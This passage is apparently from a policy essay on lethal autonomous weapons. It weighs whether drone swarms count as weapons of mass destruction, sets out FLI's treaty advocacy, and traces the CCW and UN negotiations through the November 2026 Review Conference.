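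The evidence on defences is mixed. Kallenborn recalled a model by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which about four of eight drones got past an American destroyer's defences. Few cities are as well defended. However, most people in a city are indoors, which is why the film had larger drones blow holes in walls for the small ones.

### What Ukraine has shown so far

Three years after the film, a critic replying to Aguirre's essay observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and inferred that they were not so easy to make or so useful. The war in Ukraine has greatly weakened that inference. By March 2025 drones were causing about 70% of the war's casualties, according to a New York Times report cited in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* puts the share at 80%. Casualties include the wounded, and both figures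 are second-hand, but they leave little doubt that cheap drones can kill and injure on an enormous scale. Armies have mass-produced them, and the available defences have not prevented these losses.

However, Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front were remotely controlled by people and were not working together. By Aguirre's definition, these drones are not weapons of mass destruction, however many people they kill, because they take so many people to operate.

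The reported deaths from autonomous attacks are few by comparison. The two Ukrainian cases described earlier, the test near Bakhmut and the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, together killed five people. The Bakhmut test's rate of one death for every five drones is close to the invented example's one for every four, but a manufacturer's account of ten drones is a poor guide to what 10,000 would do over a city.

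Evidence from Ukraine therefore supports Javorsky's claims about cost and numbers, but not yet her claim that very few people could kill very many. The drones mainly lack the necessary software, and armies have a strong motive to add it because it would help drones resist jamming. Scharre now thinks swarms will probably change warfare over the next several decades. He stresses that 10,000 drones acting together could do far more than 10,000 hunting separately, for example by attacking from many directions at once and repairing their own communications network.

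The danger Javorsky described may arrive sooner than that timetable suggests. Cooperation between drones matters a great deal against an army that shoots back, but drones sent to kill unarmed civilians could do terrible damage while hunting separately. Russell estimated in 2021 that a crash programme could produce mass swarms in less than two years. More than five years later, no army is known to have used a swarm anywhere near that scale, though this may reflect what armies want more than what they could build.

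### Armed groups

Javorsky expected autonomous weapons to reach criminals, terrorists and warlords through the black market. Armed groups already use drones, but far fewer than armies do. Kallenborn estimated that Islamic State used about 300 drones in one month during the battle of Mosul. Early in 2018, attackers sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, an attack that Scharre took as a sign of what was coming.

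Sceptics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack. The sect had perhaps a billion dollars, yet Kallenborn says a member fell into a vat of what it believed was botulinum toxin and came out unharmed. A commenter on *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* argued that no violent group today is as sophisticated as Aum was, and that a mass drone attack would also take time, money and production facilities. The commenter thought Hezbollah might build the capability for one, but could not hide the programme from Israeli intelligence.

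Aum's failure is less reassuring than it looks, because making a toxin requires skills that buying a quadcopter does not. Russell notes that companies already sell lethal autonomous weapons, while nobody openly sells nerve agents. The objection about production is stronger. Going from 13 drones to 10,000 would probably require a supplier, most likely a state.

### What the label gains and what it costs

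Campaigners want the label partly because it carries a stigma and has a successful precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. President Nixon came to believe they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell argues in Issues in Science and Technology that the United States and Britain have therefore already accepted the case against cheap weapons of mass destruction. Javorsky drew on the same history when she introduced the 2021 podcast, crediting the ban with helping biotechnology earn a good reputation.

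The precedent is imperfect. Armies had trouble finding a use for biological weapons, whereas drones are extremely useful to them, so a ban would require them to give up more. Russell also concedes that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a convention that had no means of verification.

The label could also have practical uses. Kallenborn suggested extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Russell would copy the controls on chemicals that can be turned into weapons, with checks on who buys drone hardware in bulk and why.

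The mass-destruction argument covers only part of what FLI wants to regulate. It doesn't apply to an autonomous tank or submarine, or to a single drone that assassinates a politician. A treaty based on it would probably resemble a compromise discussed at Tegmark's house in late 2019, which would have banned autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ammunition under 400 grams. Russell thought such a deal would be better than nothing, since it could eliminate the swarms while letting the major powers keep their large systems. He also feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit.

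The label is also awkward in Geneva because the CCW covers conventional arms. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have their own treaties, so a government that accepted the label could ask why the talks were taking place there. Kallenborn adds that many people have distrusted the phrase since politicians used it to justify the Iraq War. Javorsky's argument about selective killing is probably more useful in the CCW talks than the label, because delegates can accept it without comparing a drone to an atomic bomb.

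## What FLI asked of the UN talks and how states and militaries responded

In FLI's June 2020 position paper, Jones called a legally binding treaty banning autonomous weapons "the ideal outcome for humanity". The treaty would need to include a critical mass of the countries leading AI development. Jones also wanted an enforcement mechanism but did not insist on one, because the Biological Weapons Convention had done more good than harm without one.

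Jones doubted that the CCW would produce such a treaty, or that the countries building the weapons would adopt one, and so listed steps governments could take in the meantime. They could agree on a required level of human control, in national law or outside the CCW. They could use weapons reviews, the legal checks a state makes before fielding a new weapon. They could issue political declarations, or agree on how existing law limits autonomy, much as the Montreux process had restated the law on private military companies. Jones hoped these steps would keep people in control for now and build support for a ban later.

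The plan's weakness is that a government can offer a half-measure instead of a treaty. In November 2023 the US State Department released a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Klare (2024) wrote in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that the United States, Britain and several allies preferred voluntary limits of this kind to binding law.

### What FLI asks for now

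FLI now demands a partial ban, a version of what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which combines prohibitions with regulation. Supporters differ over what to prohibit. According to Klare, by 2024 many members of the CCW's expert group wanted to ban weapons that cannot operate under persistent human control. FLI also wants to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people.

FLI's demands have changed less since 2020 than this suggests. Jones's ban covered only weapons without meaningful human control, so FLI was never trying to prohibit every weapon with an autonomous function. In some respects it now asks for more. Under its current demands, an army could not send out a drone to hunt people, even if a commander had strictly limited its area and flight time. Rules would also cover weapons aimed at objects, which Jones mostly left alone.

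FLI has been less consistent about where states should negotiate. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said in 2024 that the CCW was "a dead end" and that the UN General Assembly should negotiate the treaty. In September 2026 Anna Hehir wanted the CCW's members to launch negotiations at their Review Conference, and in November Max Tegmark urged them to go elsewhere. These positions are compatible, since a campaign can distrust a forum and still use it when it has the chance, but they make it harder to tell how long FLI thinks states should keep trying to negotiate through the CCW.

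### Javorsky in Vienna and the votes in New York

The CCW's members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Their Review Conference in December 2021 failed to agree on negotiations. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. By then, sixty-eight countries wanted a legal instrument, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

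Austria, one of the states calling for new law, hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024, and 144 governments sent officials. Javorsky was on the fourth expert panel, about how dealing with autonomous weapons will shape future relations between humans and technology. The topic was close to her 2019 argument that these weapons are a test case for governing AI. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists her as director of FLI's Futures Programme and includes Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House on the same panel.

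Aguirre spoke on a different panel, about geopolitics. Most governments in Vienna seemed to share his wish for a binding treaty, preferably through the General Assembly, while Britain, the United States, Japan and others still preferred the CCW. This agreement with Aguirre is not evidence that FLI persuaded anyone, since Austria, for example, had called for new law in 2021.

The General Assembly then voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold consultations. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents. Ninety-six countries attended the consultations in New York in May 2025, including at least two dozen that had never joined the CCW. The vote is a poor measure of support for a treaty, because the United States opposed binding rules but did not vote against the resolution. Another resolution in 2025 sent the work back to Geneva. It called on CCW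 members to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

### The expert group's last session

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings on those elements over three years. Members agreed on a general description of lethal autonomous weapons. They also agreed that complying with the law of war requires human judgment and control, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

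States reached consensus partly by leaving things out. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final text does not mention ethics, predictability, reliability or the ability to trace what a weapon did. A week later, the Red Cross told the preparatory meeting that the text also lacked bans on weapons that target people and on unpredictable weapons, though both bans had broad support. These are two of the three bans FLI wants.

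Delegates at that meeting disagreed on whether the two-tier approach had survived. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France and Spain thought it had, while Cuba regretted its loss. Both readings are defensible, because the report contains restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but using such weapons is already unlawful, so the first tier adds little.

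By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. On 23 September FLI cosponsored a forum in New York with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, as well as the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. At the forum, Hehir said that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text" and should now launch treaty negotiations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). This made the agreement sound firmer than it was, because the expert group's mandate was to draft elements "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. Israel's delegate had stressed earlier that month that the report should be read that way.

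Four of the six governments soon joined Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. All four had backed a treaty in Vienna two years earlier, so their support for binding rules did not begin at the forum.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments arrived at the Review Conference on 16 November with very different plans. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the seven states' proposal. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested a slower timetable, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States set out its plan in a working paper of 4 November, which *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes at length.

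| Plan | Time allowed | Intended result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol | Binding |
| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol | Binding |
| United States | Five more years | An instrument | Nonbinding |
| Adopted on 21 November | Two years | An instrument | Undecided |

A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the majority had given up its demand for a protocol and offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3.30, "elaborate" had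 replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the deal proved that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). Tegmark called the deal "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he asked frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

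Tegmark is mostly right about the substance, since the members did not promise any particular rule and each can veto the result. But "empty" is a little strong, because the United States had asked for five years and a nonbinding instrument and got neither. Thöni also expects the talks to sort out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That would be the two-tier approach again, although Russia had just kept the wording for it out of the text.

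### The case against a treaty

The opposing governments mainly argue that existing law is enough. In its working paper, the United States said nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions. It argued that autonomy, used properly, can "reduce the risks to civilians". It also thought states could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changes. A treaty, it said, would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it.

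Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. India asked for more time to deliberate, and warned against stigmatising new technology, impeding legitimate research or ignoring that states face "different security realities". Israel focused more on the forum than on the law, and regarded the expert group's success as proof that the CCW was the right place to continue.

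The Americans' own statement that month is the best reply to the argument from existing law. Their delegate said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. If the experts of 128 states have not settled these points after more than a decade, a commander can hardly be expected to know the answers. Russia's position makes the problem worse, because control that each state defines for itself could mean almost anything. The United States can fairly reply that a treaty might lock in the wrong details. Technical standards should therefore go in an annex that is easy to amend, but this risk is a poor reason to reject a simple rule against hunting people.

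Opponents' long-standing objection that nobody knew what a treaty would cover has also weakened. In September, the American delegate praised the agreed description of these weapons as flexible and clear. An earlier draft of that description, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". It is still unclear what counts as selecting, but many treaties contain terms that states continue to argue about.

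A more serious objection is that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes this argument about AI rules in general. It says China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so regulation would mostly hold back the United States. Singapore, which does not oppose binding rules in principle, made a milder version of the argument at the September meeting. Its delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building the weapons.

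The difficulty of verification makes this objection stronger. An inspector in a warehouse could not tell a piloted drone from an autonomous one with the same hardware, and an army could install the autonomous software the night before an attack. Jones's point about the Biological Weapons Convention only partly answers this, because the Soviet Union violated the treaty.

FLI has a better answer, which is that it wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people. An army that obeyed this ban could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, missiles and drones, subject to rules. If its enemy cheated, it would be at some disadvantage, particularly against infantry, but it could still defend itself. This answer would not work for a ban on all autonomy in weapons.

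### American policy

The United States already has its own rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It did not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Jones hoped for this kind of national measure in 2020, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without anyone else's approval.

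The political mood has changed since then. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone work. The command will give autonomous weapons a large, permanent constituency inside the military, which is how Javorsky expected weapons to become entrenched. The plan does not mean that the Pentagon has dropped human judgment.

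The United States has also become less willing to accept nonbinding measures, which makes its case for them in Geneva harder to believe. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that provided for a three-day exchange of views, though it had supported a similar one a year earlier. Its delegation said the resolution risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At a 2026 summit on military AI, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration of shared principles, and Capacity reported that the United States and China did not sign.

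### The landmine treaty as a test

Campaigners who want to leave the CCW often cite landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened its rules on mines, banning undetectable anti-personnel mines and restricting others. Many governments found this too weak, so they negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW and signed it in Ottawa the following year. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted the CCW's rules but never joined the Ottawa treaty, so landmines allow a comparison between a consensus text that includes the major powers and a stronger treaty that does not.

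For about 25 years the stronger treaty did better. Around 160 countries joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. Even the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But the treaty did not stop Russia from laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

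A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face that kind of strain sooner, because drones are now central to how armies expect to fight, while landmines were fairly marginal for the major powers by 1997. Countries bordering Russia would be reluctant to give up a weapon that Russia was keeping. A treaty could still influence manufacturers, exports and the many governments that face no such threat, and it would give soldiers and engineers a clear rule to cite when they refuse to cooperate.

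Supporters of a treaty may also be less united than they appear. Edwards reports the campaigners' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, while Farge puts support at the Review Conference at around 100. Fewer still may be willing to move the talks out of the CCW in Geneva. South Africa backed a treaty in Vienna and wanted a negotiating mandate this year, but it told the September meeting not to move the talks outside the CCW. Brazil and Germany also called the CCW the best or right place for the work. All three spoke before Russia had the word "negotiate" removed, and they may since have changed their minds.

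States that want a treaty lose little by attending the Geneva talks until 2028, as long as they start drafting one elsewhere at the same time. India and South Korea dislike the idea of parallel rules, but mines have had two sets of rules since the 1990s without obvious harm. A draft that 70 or 100 countries were ready to sign would also give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain in Geneva, which they lack while they can use a veto without consequence.
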